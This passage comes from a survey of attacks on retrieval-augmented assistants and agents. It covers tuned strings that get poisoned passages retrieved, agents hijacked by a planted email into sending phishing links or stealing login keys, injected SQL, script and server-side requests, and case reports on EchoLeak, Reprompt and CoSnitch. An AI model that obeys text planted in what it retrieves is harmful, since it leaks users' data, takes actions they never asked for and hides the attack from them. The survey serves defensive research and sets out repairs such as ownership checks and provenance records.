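Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, object that most earlier tests of indirect injection avoided the search. In some, the user asked about the latest email and the researchers made sure that email was malicious. In others, the collection held a single malicious text. Such tests measure what happens after the malicious text is retrieved, but don't show whether the system would have retrieved it.

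Chang and colleagues planted a payload in 11 standard collections and asked 100 questions of each. The payload included no text written to help the search find it, and it never ranked in the top five results. It was a general instruction to answer "Yes" and did not mention the subject of any question, so it was harder to retrieve than the kettle review would be. Even so, a payload that works well when a researcher pastes it into the context may never be retrieved by the search.

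Their attack adds a short string, usually ten tokens, to the front of the payload only to raise the score. The attacker knows the question and can query the embedding model through the supplier's ordinary paid service, but can't see the collection and may plant only one item. The attack program generates thousands of random strings, scores them, makes the tokens in the best ones more likely in the next batch, and repeats this 30 times. For one of OpenAI's embedding models, this cost $0.21 per question.

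With these strings, the planted item reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. On harder collections, such as ArguAna, a collection of arguments, longer strings usually got it there more than 80% of the time. Putting the question in front, as PoisonedRAG does, worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

The size of the collection again made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues found that success was better predicted by the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which the planted item has to beat. In a small medical collection this score averaged 0.64, and every attempt succeeded. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, it averaged about 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when the attack failed. If the same holds for the shop, a popular kettle with dozens of reviews about noise is better protected than a new model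 with two such reviews, however many products the shop sells.

The attacker still needs a good guess about which embedding model the application uses. Strings tuned on a small Qwen model from Alibaba reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, whereas strings tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. The strings transferred much better than those Zhong and colleagues tested, but not reliably.

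### Hijacked actions

Planted text can do more than mislead a reader with a false answer, because a hijacked agent can act on its own. Chang and colleagues tested this on an agent with access to a mailbox from the Enron email archive. The agent could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run code. They prepared ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask and planted one malicious email for each.

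A single agent running on GPT-4o retrieved the planted email almost every time, but how often it carried out the attack depended on the task. It sent a phishing link to the owner's contacts in 92% of runs with the basic attack, and in 98% when the email also contained the question. It ran a malicious script in only 2% to 4% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is less likely to act on text that looks openly harmful than on requests for routine email work.

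That caution disappeared when several agents shared the job. In a system where one agent searches the mail and another runs code, the same model ran a script that stole private login keys in 72% of runs, or 80% with the question added. The agent that runs the code receives only a request from a teammate, not the malicious email, so the researchers think it may treat the script as harmless. They also rewrote the payload for the multi-agent system, so the use of several agents may not explain the whole increase. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose less, from about a quarter of runs alone to about 40% as part of a team.

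In the multi-agent test, putting the question in front of the payload also got the email retrieved every time, and led to theft in 56% of runs. The search was evidently a weak barrier in that mailbox. It was a stronger barrier when the payload was a self-copying message with a phishing link, because the agent reworded the user's question before searching. With only the question in front, that email reached the top five results 56% of the time, while the tuned string got it there every time.

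### Useless answers

An attacker may also want to make the assistant unhelpful. The shop's staff can easily count outright refusals, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, study a less obvious result they call soft failure, in which the answer is fluent and on topic but doesn't tell the user anything. In their example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The assistant discusses the song and mentions disagreements that the attacker invented, but never commits to an answer.

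The attacker plants one document per question and can see only the application's replies. The document contains the question, a passage that continues from it, and a payload that makes the matter look disputed or uncertain. A language model rewrites the payload over several rounds. A language model also scores how useful each resulting answer would be, and the attack keeps the payloads whose answers score closest to the low target.

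Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three collections. The application had answered all of these questions properly before the attack. On three small models (two versions of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B), soft failures made up 82% to 92% of answers on Natural Questions and 94% to 98% on a set of financial questions. On HotpotQA, 80% to 82% of answers were soft failures and up to 14% were refusals.

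The same kind of usefulness score guided the attack and measured its success, which could make the attack look more effective than it was. The researchers checked the scoring against the judgments of four graduate students and against other models, and report that it was reliable. The models are a more serious limitation, since all three date from 2023 and the tests on commercial models were small.

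A shop might find this the hardest of the three attacks to notice, because a customer who gets a vague answer about a kettle will probably assume that the reviews disagree.

### Memory as a store

An assistant's long-term memory is also a retrieval system, because the program saves notes from one conversation and searches them in later ones. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a payload that returned this way after a reset. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks on memory with attacks on document collections, because in both the attacker plants the text before the search that returns it. It lists three attacks on memory, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records that affect an agent's later searches, plans or actions.

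An indirect attack on memory doesn't require permission to write to the store, because instructions planted in a kettle review could get the assistant to save a note for the attacker. The note may later look like something the customer said, unless the program records its source.

Saving a note adds one more step that can fail, but a saved note, like a review left in place, gets repeated chances to work. If it had a 9% chance of working on each question, it would have about a 61% chance of working at least once in ten independent questions. The memory stored for a customer probably holds few other notes about kettles. If competition from other notes matters there as it did in Chang and colleagues' collections, a planted note should easily rank high.

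### Keeping planted text out

The most direct defence is to control who can write to the index, but researchers have given it little attention. Of the 64 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 mainly concern text planted before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 papers on defences mainly concern protecting the collection itself, for instance by checking what enters it or recording where each text came from.

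None of the experiments above measured the effect of restricting who can add text to the index, because all of them let the attacker plant text. An index that only trusted staff can edit would shut out a malicious reviewer, but a shop that wants customer reviews can't have one. The shop could still limit how many reviews of a product each account may post. PoisonedRAG's success rose with the number of planted passages until they filled the available places in the retrieved results, so a limit should help, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

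A provenance record stores who supplied each passage, when, and by what route. The record doesn't block anything by itself, but the shop's program could use it to limit reviews from new accounts to one place in the context, and staff could use it to find everything else a malicious account had posted. To cover memory, the record would have to follow the text from the review into the note.

Researchers have measured filters and changes to the search more thoroughly. The first four rows below use Natural Questions and the last uses HotpotQA.

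| Defence | Experiment | Attack success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question before searching | Zou and colleagues, false answers | 97% | 87% |
| Reword the question before searching | Zhang and colleagues, useless answers | 97% | 91% |
| Remove exact duplicates | Zou and colleagues, false answers | 97% | 97% |
| Pass on 10 passages instead of 4 | Zhang and colleagues, useless answers | 97% | 99% |
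| Pass on 50 passages instead of 5 | Zou and colleagues, false answers | 99% | 41% |

Rewording the question weakens the attack a little because the attacker tuned the planted passage to a different wording. Chang and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and that it recovered completely when the attacker tuned the passage to several wordings at once.

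Giving the model more retrieved passages was a much better defence against attacks that plant false answers than against attacks that make its answers useless. This may be because a false answer has to outweigh the genuine passages, while a single document disputing them can be enough to make a model hedge. The two experiments used different models and very different numbers of passages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

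Another filter uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Gibberish usually has high perplexity, but GPT-4 wrote PoisonedRAG's false passages in ordinary prose, and any threshold that caught most of them also rejected a large share of genuine text. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that the filter rates a planted document as more suspicious than a genuine one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.55 on Natural Questions, 0.76 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on the financial questions, where the planted documents usually had lower perplexity than the genuine ones. Chang and colleagues' strings stood out at first, but a simple adaptation made them look more natural than the genuine documents.

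*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports preliminary results in which training the embedding model on planted passages reduced attack success without making ordinary searches worse.

Keyword search completely stopped Zhong and colleagues' gibberish, which suggests combining the two kinds of search as a defence. Chang and colleagues did not test such combinations, or a second model that reranks the results, but say that either might weaken their attack. PoisonedRAG would be a harder test for keyword search, because its passages begin with the exact words of the question.

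### Tracing a bad answer

After an application gives a bad answer, Cui and Liu's method looks for the retrieved text that caused it. The application logs each question, its answer and the exact passages the model received. When a user or monitor flags an answer, the tracing program searches those passages for the answer's wording, masks any matching text and runs the model again. If the bad answer persists, the program repeats the test with whole passages, then with sentences and phrases in the passage that most affected the answer. Each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases, which keeps the cost modest even with a commercial model.

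Marking planted text precisely lets staff remove a false sentence and keep the rest of a useful page. Cui and Liu measured precision by dividing the number of characters shared by the marked text and the planted claim by the number in at least one of them. Averaged over six language models, this overlap was between 0.84 and 0.97 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and between 0.67 and 0.94 on MS MARCO. Three older methods that they adapted to mark phrases scored between 0.19 and 0.81.

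Tracing can begin only after someone notices a bad answer, so it doesn't prevent the first one. It works best on false answers, because they usually share words with the planted claim. A vague reply about a disputed kettle gives the program much less to search for.

### Laboratory collections and live indexes

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a question, planted a text for it and then asked that question. A real attacker has to guess what people will ask and how an agent might reword it. The attacker also has to get the text into the index and keep it there. Zou and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so no editor could undo their changes. A web search service may take weeks to visit a page, and it may ignore the page as spam or rank it low because nobody links to the site. Zhang and colleagues accept that their attack may be less effective where operators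 check sources and filter what they take in.

Live indexes can also be easier targets than laboratory ones. A laboratory test usually tries the planted text against one question in one search, but a real review is exposed to many differently worded questions. The index may also contain text that human visitors can't see and so never report. A mailbox comes closest to the laboratory conditions, since anyone who knows the address can add a document to it. EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued in 2025, arose in this kind of store and let a poisoned email extract private data.

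## Experiments on unsafe handling of model output

Security researchers studied databases, browser pages and other sinks long before language models existed. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) worked out how attacks on eight classic web flaws proceed when a model sits between the attacker and the sink. They concluded that the model, sometimes acting as a confused deputy, usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output rather than creating the flaw itself.

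They found documented cases for five of the eight: database queries, browser pages, template engines, command shells and record lookups. They constructed the other three by analogy: XML parsing, forged requests to an assistant's memory and server-side web requests. They ran an experiment only on server-side web requests.

### Database queries

Parameterised queries, the usual protection against SQL injection, help much less when the model writes the whole query from a customer's question, because there is no fixed command to insert the customer's text into. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL, since the model will translate a plain request for everyone's email addresses into a valid query.

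In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested these attacks on a mock job-listings site. Its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and used LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so only the wording of the prompt restricted its queries. The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times.

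With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, changed another person's phone number and listed the whole user table every time the researchers asked it to. They then added instructions that prohibited changes and limited each user to reading their own records. These instructions stopped some simple attempts, but other wordings got past both restrictions in every run. To enforce the limit on reading, the program put the logged-in user's ID number in the prompt, but a user could still get the model to treat them as someone else.

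The last two attacks were indirect, with the payload in a job posting. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. It always worked when the chatbot could run one query per question, and 60% of the time when it could run several. The other attack, which needed several queries, began when a victim asked about the available jobs. The chatbot replaced the email address on a user's account with the attacker's, then answered the question normally. The change would let the attacker take over the account. This attack worked in all 30 runs.

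These rates are out of date. Even in 2023, Pedro and colleagues couldn't reproduce the account takeover on GPT-4, though most of the other attacks worked on all the models they tried. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on newer models, but they didn't try to refine the techniques.

Pedro and colleagues tested four repairs on a bookshop application. Giving the chatbot a read-only database account stopped every attack that changed data, including the account takeover. A program that rewrote each query to cover only the logged-in user's rows stopped the attacks that read other people's data, and took less than two milliseconds. Loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand also stopped those attacks, but made the prompt longer. None of these three repairs stopped the attack that made the chatbot give a false answer about jobs, because that attack used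 only permitted database operations. The fourth repair, a second model that inspected the query results, caught it, but an attacker may be able to fool the second model too.

LlamaIndex, another library for building such applications, ran model-written queries on a SQLite database, and a malicious query could create files on the server. Its developers also put the check in the database, by having SQLite's own permission system refuse the dangerous operation. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, gave the same flaw to an AI coding agent to fix. The agent's fix searched queries for forbidden words, so it rejected harmless queries that happened to contain one. SQLite avoids this problem because it checks permissions after determining what the query would do.

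### Browser pages

Cross-site scripting occurs when a website puts untrusted text into a page without cleaning it and the browser runs any script in that text. The script acts within the visitor's session, so it may be able to read the token that keeps the visitor logged in. When the page shows a model's output, the attacker doesn't have to submit the script to the page. A payload can get the model to write the script, or to repeat one from its input, and the application then puts it into the page as part of the reply.

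In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that DeepSeek's chat page would run a script contained in the model's reply, and that the script could read the user's login token. The reply appeared in the same conversation, so an attacker would first have to get the payload into a victim's chat. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that this step is unnecessary if an application saves the model's output in a ticket, report or comment and later shows it to someone else.

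The conventional repair is to treat the model's reply as untrusted and encode or clean it just before display. Cleaning it earlier can miss some messages, as happened in an attempt to repair a flaw in the chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT. Its developers had switched off cleaning in the component that displays messages, and they fixed the flaw by switching cleaning back on. The AI agent that Ma and colleagues tested on this flaw instead cleaned messages at an earlier step and missed those that reached the page by another route. In that study, 15 of the 20 combinations of agent and model failed to repair any of the page flaws they were given.

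Cleaning of this kind removes scripts but may leave ordinary links and pictures, through which data can still leave the application.

### Template engines

A template engine evaluates expressions in a template, such as one that calculates a total price. If untrusted text becomes part of the template, the engine evaluates any expressions in that text too, which with some engines can lead to commands running on the server. A model can pass such expressions along in its reply. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Fengyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) documents this in an application that passed the model's reply directly to the Jinja2 engine as a template.

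Suppose the kettle shop emails each customer a dispatch letter that includes a short note written by the assistant. If the program pastes the note into the template and then runs the template engine, the engine will evaluate anything in the note that looks like an expression. The repair is to run the engine on the staff's template and supply the note as a value, so that the same characters appear in the letter as text. This separates code from data, as a parameterised query does, and is possible here because the staff wrote the template and the model supplies only the note.

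### Command shells and generated programs

In command injection, a program similarly builds an operating system command out of untrusted text, and the shell runs more than the programmer intended. Snyk Labs, a security research group, reported that the command tool in aws-mcp-server could run commands it was not meant to run. The server lets an assistant manage Amazon cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-5277.

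Such a server often runs on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't connect to it. A coding assistant on that machine can connect to it, and also reads files that outsiders may have written. An attacker can therefore use the assistant to reach an existing flaw in the server. Any command the attacker runs this way has the server's privileges, which may include access to the company's cloud storage.

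The usual repair is to start one specific program without a shell and pass it a list of separate arguments, so that nothing in an argument can start a second command. The server should also check the arguments, because a permitted program can still do damage. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies an additional defence in the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. This defence can't replace a repair in the server, because a description is only text that the model reads.

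Some applications run whole programs that the model has written. Asked about a spreadsheet, for instance, the model writes a short Python program, and the application runs it and reports the result. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian left these applications out as lying beyond traditional web flaws. The best-known early study is by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on someone else's machine. Despite the surnames, this is not the team that built HouYi.)

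The tool LLMSmith searched the source code of 11 frameworks for paths from functions that app developers use to functions that run code. Its results led researchers to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17, and the findings received 13 CVE numbers. The paths were short, averaging between two and about six function calls, and most of the flaws happened because the framework ran the model's code without checking it.

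The researchers then tried 51 apps that seemed likely to have such flaws. Because a model can invent a plausible result, they first checked whether each app really ran code, and 20 did. Sixteen apps allowed remote code execution, and 14 let the researchers take full control of the server. One more app was open to SQL injection, for a total of 17. About two-thirds of the 34 failures happened because the app crashed or couldn't run code at all, so those failures provide little evidence about defences. The apps date from 2023, and the researchers had searched for vulnerable ones, so the one-third success rate is not an estimate for apps in general.

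Filtering works poorly here because the application's purpose is to run whatever program the question requires. The framework PandasAI, for example, ran code in a restricted environment, but the researchers still escaped it. A few apps avoided the problem by running the code in the user's browser, where it couldn't access the server. That made them slow to load and limited the libraries the code could use. Auto-GPT ran each program in a container isolated from the rest of the machine, which stopped LLMSmith's attacks. Other researchers, however, had already found a way out of an earlier version.

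### XML parsers and forged memories

XML is an older format for structured documents. A document can define an abbreviation whose content comes from a file or a web address, and a parser that permits this fetches and inserts that content. An attacker who controls the document can therefore make the server read one of its own files. In a scenario constructed by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, an assistant turns a clerk's plain description of a new user into XML for an old administrative system. The attacker asks for a document that includes such a definition, the model copies the definition into the XML, and the parser fetches the content. They did not test the scenario, and the attacker would also need some way to see the inserted content. The repair is to configure the parser to ignore these definitions, which most applications do not need.

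Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's other untested scenario starts outside the model, with cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site accepts the request as genuine. The forged request saves a false note in an AI assistant's memory, such as the wrong account for a payment. The note has no effect until the user asks for payment details, perhaps weeks later, and the assistant retrieves it. The conventional repair is to require a secret token that the malicious page can't know and to check which site sent the request. They would also require confirmation before important notes are saved and record where each note came from.

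### Looking up someone else's order

Many websites have let visitors see other people's records by changing a number in a web address, because the program found the record without checking who was asking. An assistant can have the same flaw, and exploiting it requires almost no skill. In 2025 the researcher Sumit Shah described a public chatbot that gave other customers' email addresses and shipping details to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and visitors could try as many as they liked. Their questions barely counted as attacks on the model, since answering them was the job its developers had given it.

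The kettle shop's order lookup shows how the repair works. Suppose the customer with account 204 persuades the assistant to request order 7731, which belongs to account 518. Without an ownership check, the program searches for

order number = 7731

and adds the record to the context. From then on, only the model's reluctance protects the other customer. If the model gives in 30% of the time, 30% of such requests leak an address. With the check, the program searches for

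order number = 7731 and owner = 204

and finds nothing. The leak rate is zero even if the model gives in every time, because it can't reveal a record it never received.

In the repaired shop, the account number used to search for an order must come from the login session. The model supplies only the order number, and the program adds the account number after the model has finished writing. Pedro and colleagues had put the equivalent number in the prompt and relied on the model to use it in its query, so a false claim in the chat could change the query. A shop that lets guests track orders without logging in needs another proof of ownership, such as a code from the confirmation email.

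The check doesn't stop the kettle review, which steals the customer's own address, so the shop has to stop that leak at the page.

### The TicketOracle experiment

In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider can't reach. A typical target is an administrative page that accepts connections only from the same machine. An assistant makes this easier if it has a tool that fetches any address the model supplies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a mock concert website called TicketOracle to measure how often models would make such requests.

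TicketOracle's assistant answers questions about events, prices and reviews. The model has one tool, which requests a web address and returns the response, cut to a fixed length. The same machine runs an administrative service that holds user records and can delete users and events. The researchers deliberately left out any check on the addresses. Their attacker has no password and can only chat with the assistant or post text about an event, but can guess common administrative addresses. The attacker always supplies the address, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would work out an address without one being supplied.

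Four of the five scenarios are direct attacks through the chat:

- In port probing, the assistant contacts a numbered connection point on the server, and its reply reveals whether a service is running there.
- In the data leak, it fetches the user records and repeats them.
- In the state change, it requests an address that deletes a user or an event.
- In the blind attack, the request also changes something on the server, but the response is empty, so the attacker sees no result.

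In the fifth scenario, the attacker plants the instruction in a review, and the assistant reads it when an innocent user asks about the concert.

The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts per scenario. An attempt counted as a success only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result to the user. For the blind attack, they instead checked the server's log for the request. They ran the tests first with a plain system prompt, then with a hardened one that listed the permitted addresses and event names and told the model to refuse anything else. The table gives successes out of ten.

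| Model | Port probing, plain | Data leak, plain | State change, plain | Blind, plain | Planted review, plain | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
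| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model. With that prompt, the planted review went from five successes to none on GPT-oss, but from six to ten on Llama. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that hardening made the attack stronger. However, they had also changed the payload by adding a false claim that the attacker's target was now on the list of permitted addresses, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that such a list can fail completely when it exists only as text in the prompt.

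GPT-oss and Gemini always carried out the state change and never carried out the blind request. The two requests have the same kind of effect on the server, so the models' responses can't have been based on the harm each request would do. They probably depended on something in the wording or the address.

The application was identical for all seven models, so the differences in the plain-prompt columns must come from how the models responded to these payloads. A company's application could move from the top of the table to the bottom if the company changed only the model. It could also move back up without the company noticing if the supplier replaced the model.

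Zero successes in ten attempts is limited evidence that a model resists these prompts. A model that complied a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten independent attempts about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). These attempts weren't independent, because each set of ten took place in a single conversation, with the model's earlier answers in context. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words as the attempts went on. The researchers also didn't tune their prompts to the models that refused, as a determined attacker would.

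The experiment can't show how common the flaw is, because the researchers built it into the program. They also never ran a version with a check in the code, so their advice that such checks matter most rests on good reasoning about how the checks work, not on an experimental result. In their proposed repair, the model names an event and the program builds the address from a list of valid ones. The program also rejects internal addresses, including any that a permitted page redirects to. Network rules can block the server's access to internal services as a second barrier, and the administrative service should require its own login.

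### Counting the flaws on record

Ma and colleagues examined how many recorded flaws involve a model. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components that Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, lists as targets. Five researchers read the records and reconstructed how each attack worked. The attack needed the model at some step in only 41 cases (1.4%). Another 75 cases concerned software for language models, but the attack worked without the model doing anything, for example by loading a malicious file.

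| Where the model's output went | Recorded flaws |
|---|---|
| Code or expressions that the application ran | 20 |
| Database queries | 7 |
| Tool calls and other agent actions | 7 |
| Pages or other displays | 4 |
| Programs that parse the output | 3 |

The flaws that involved the model were unusually serious, with 51% rated critical. They also took more work to fix. Developers changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the 75 flaws that didn't involve the model.

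These counts mostly support Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's conclusion, since about two-thirds of the 41 are familiar kinds of injection. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, also found mainly established weaknesses such as code and command injection. But their conclusion fits less well with the largest group in the table, generated code, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian left out. A web page that displays unsanitized text is flawed whether or not a model wrote the text. An application that runs whatever program a model writes doesn't have an older flaw of this kind, because its designers created the danger when they decided to run the model's code.

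Vulnerability records also miss most of this software because they cover published components. A flaw in the kettle shop's own assistant would probably never get an entry. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched source code directly for routes from a prompt to a sink and found suspicious ones in 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and had fixed five of them. The number confirmed may be so much lower because some findings were false alarms and some developers never replied.

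## Case reports of flaws in deployed assistants

Vulnerability records often leave out assistants that companies run on their own servers, so much of what is publicly known about their flaws comes from researchers' case reports. One of the most detailed reports describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it in 2025, and vendors have also fixed the other flaws this section compares with it.

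### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's material. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, shared sites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the context. Although only employees can ask it questions, the context can include emails sent by anyone. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Itay Ravia (2025) of Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, explains how an outsider could exploit this.

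The attack began with an email that carried a payload. The payload did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a work question and the search returned part of the email. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search ranked passages, so they couldn't tune the text to it as Chang and colleagues did in their experiments. Instead, they wrote a long email that touched on several common workplace subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

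Microsoft's classifier was meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. It let this email through because the instructions read like requests to the employee. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples. More examples might help, but a genuine customer email can also ask an employee to gather documents, and the employee may well want Copilot to read it.

Once the email was in the context, the model could use everything else there: the files and messages retrieved for the question, the earlier conversation, and details such as the user's name. The payload included an instruction to pick out the most sensitive item, so the attacker didn't need to know what the company had. The attacker could steal only what was in the context, so an employee who asked about holiday rules would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned merger.

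Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the researchers had to get the data out through its answer. They first had the model write a link to their server with the stolen data in the address. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them in Markdown, the notation that chat models use for formatting. The researchers used a less common form, which the software didn't remove. The employee would still have had to click the link.

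The same gap in the filter also let through pictures, which a browser loads without a click. But the browser blocked the attacker's picture. Microsoft's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load pictures, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

Most sites on the list were Microsoft's own, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site first. Another, in Teams, required no action from the victim. The browser requested the picture from Teams, and Teams then sent the attacker's server a request whose address contained the data. In *EchoLeak*, a study of the public reports, Reddy and Gujral (2025) classify this step as server-side request forgery, the flaw that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built into TicketOracle.

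The payload also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken picture. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent, though the victim does have to use the assistant.

Fortune (2025) quotes Gruss, of Aim Security, as saying that Microsoft's attempts to block such attacks failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many places to attack. That explanation fits the classifier, which had to judge the purpose of a text, better than it fits the later barriers. A link filter that misses part of a notation and an approved site that fetches outside addresses are ordinary programming flaws that programmers can repair exactly.

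### What Microsoft changed

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use.

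The public accounts are less clear about the repair. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded images and the less common form of link from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. They relied on published material and did not test the product.

It's also unclear whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that companies could configure Copilot to ignore outside email, and that the default settings left them exposed. Ravia's article says that, to the best of the group's knowledge, no setting could have prevented the attack. If the setting worked as *EchoLeak* implies, it would have blocked the attack but also stopped Copilot from helping with email from outside the company.

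Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against the steps of the attack, but these ratings are best treated as informed opinion. They describe the ratings as theoretical and say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, yet a note on the ratings refers to "our tests". They argue that a hard separation between outside text and internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but their table marks this separation as failing to stop the zero-click leak.

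Accounts differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim is narrower and easier to defend. He says earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious resource or could take only very restricted data.

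### A calendar invitation

In January 2026 Miggo, an application security firm, described a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that attackers could exploit without a link or picture. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of calendar events to answer questions about a user's day. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attacker put the payload in an event's description and sent the victim an invitation.

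The payload took effect when the victim asked a routine question about their schedule. Gemini then created a new event and wrote summaries of the victim's private meetings in it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the attacker could see that event in some companies' configurations. A filter on outside links would not have stopped this leak, because the attacker could read the summaries in the calendar.

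Creating an event is an ordinary request to a calendar assistant, and Miggo's researchers said that each instruction looked plausible on its own. The instructions became harmful because of what Gemini could read, combined with who could see what it wrote. Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw.

### Prompts carried in links

Some assistants accept a question in a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that used this feature of Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. When the victim clicked a link to the genuine Microsoft site, the attacker's prompt ran in the victim's logged-in session.

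This falls between direct and indirect injection because the attacker wrote the text, but the application received it as if the victim had typed it. Training a model to trust its user more than outside documents doesn't help, because the application has already labeled the attacker's text as the user's.

Copilot had safeguards against sending private information to outside sites, but they checked only the first request. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from a web address before fetching the page. When the researchers had it repeat the request, it sent the phrase. The attacker's server could then answer each request with the next instruction. In the demonstration, the server collected the user's name and location and a summary of their last conversation.

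The Reprompt attack made Microsoft Copilot, a product in public use, fetch new instructions from a server. The original link therefore didn't reveal what the attacker would take, and the exchange continued even after the victim closed the tab. Greshake and colleagues had used the same idea in 2023, making an assistant fetch new instructions from a mock server. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates the patch to January 2026. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product.

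Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second attack on Copilot Personal that also started with a link. The link's address normally only filled in the prompt, and the user had to press Enter to run it, but an undocumented setting in the address made the prompt run immediately. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically, until Copilot named the setting in a reply. They then built a link with the setting and confirmed that it worked.

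CoSnitch could reach more data than Reprompt because users can connect other accounts to Copilot, including Gmail, Google Drive and calendars. The prompt could make Copilot search those accounts, put the results in a web address and fetch that address. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password in plain text. The attacker did not have to break into Gmail, because the user had already authorised Copilot to read it.

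Varonis also found that hidden text on a prepared web page could make Copilot save an instruction in its long-term memory when a user asked it to summarise the page. The summary looked normal, but the saved instruction affected later conversations until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives CoSnitch's catalogue number as CVE-2026-24301.

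### A repair and its successor

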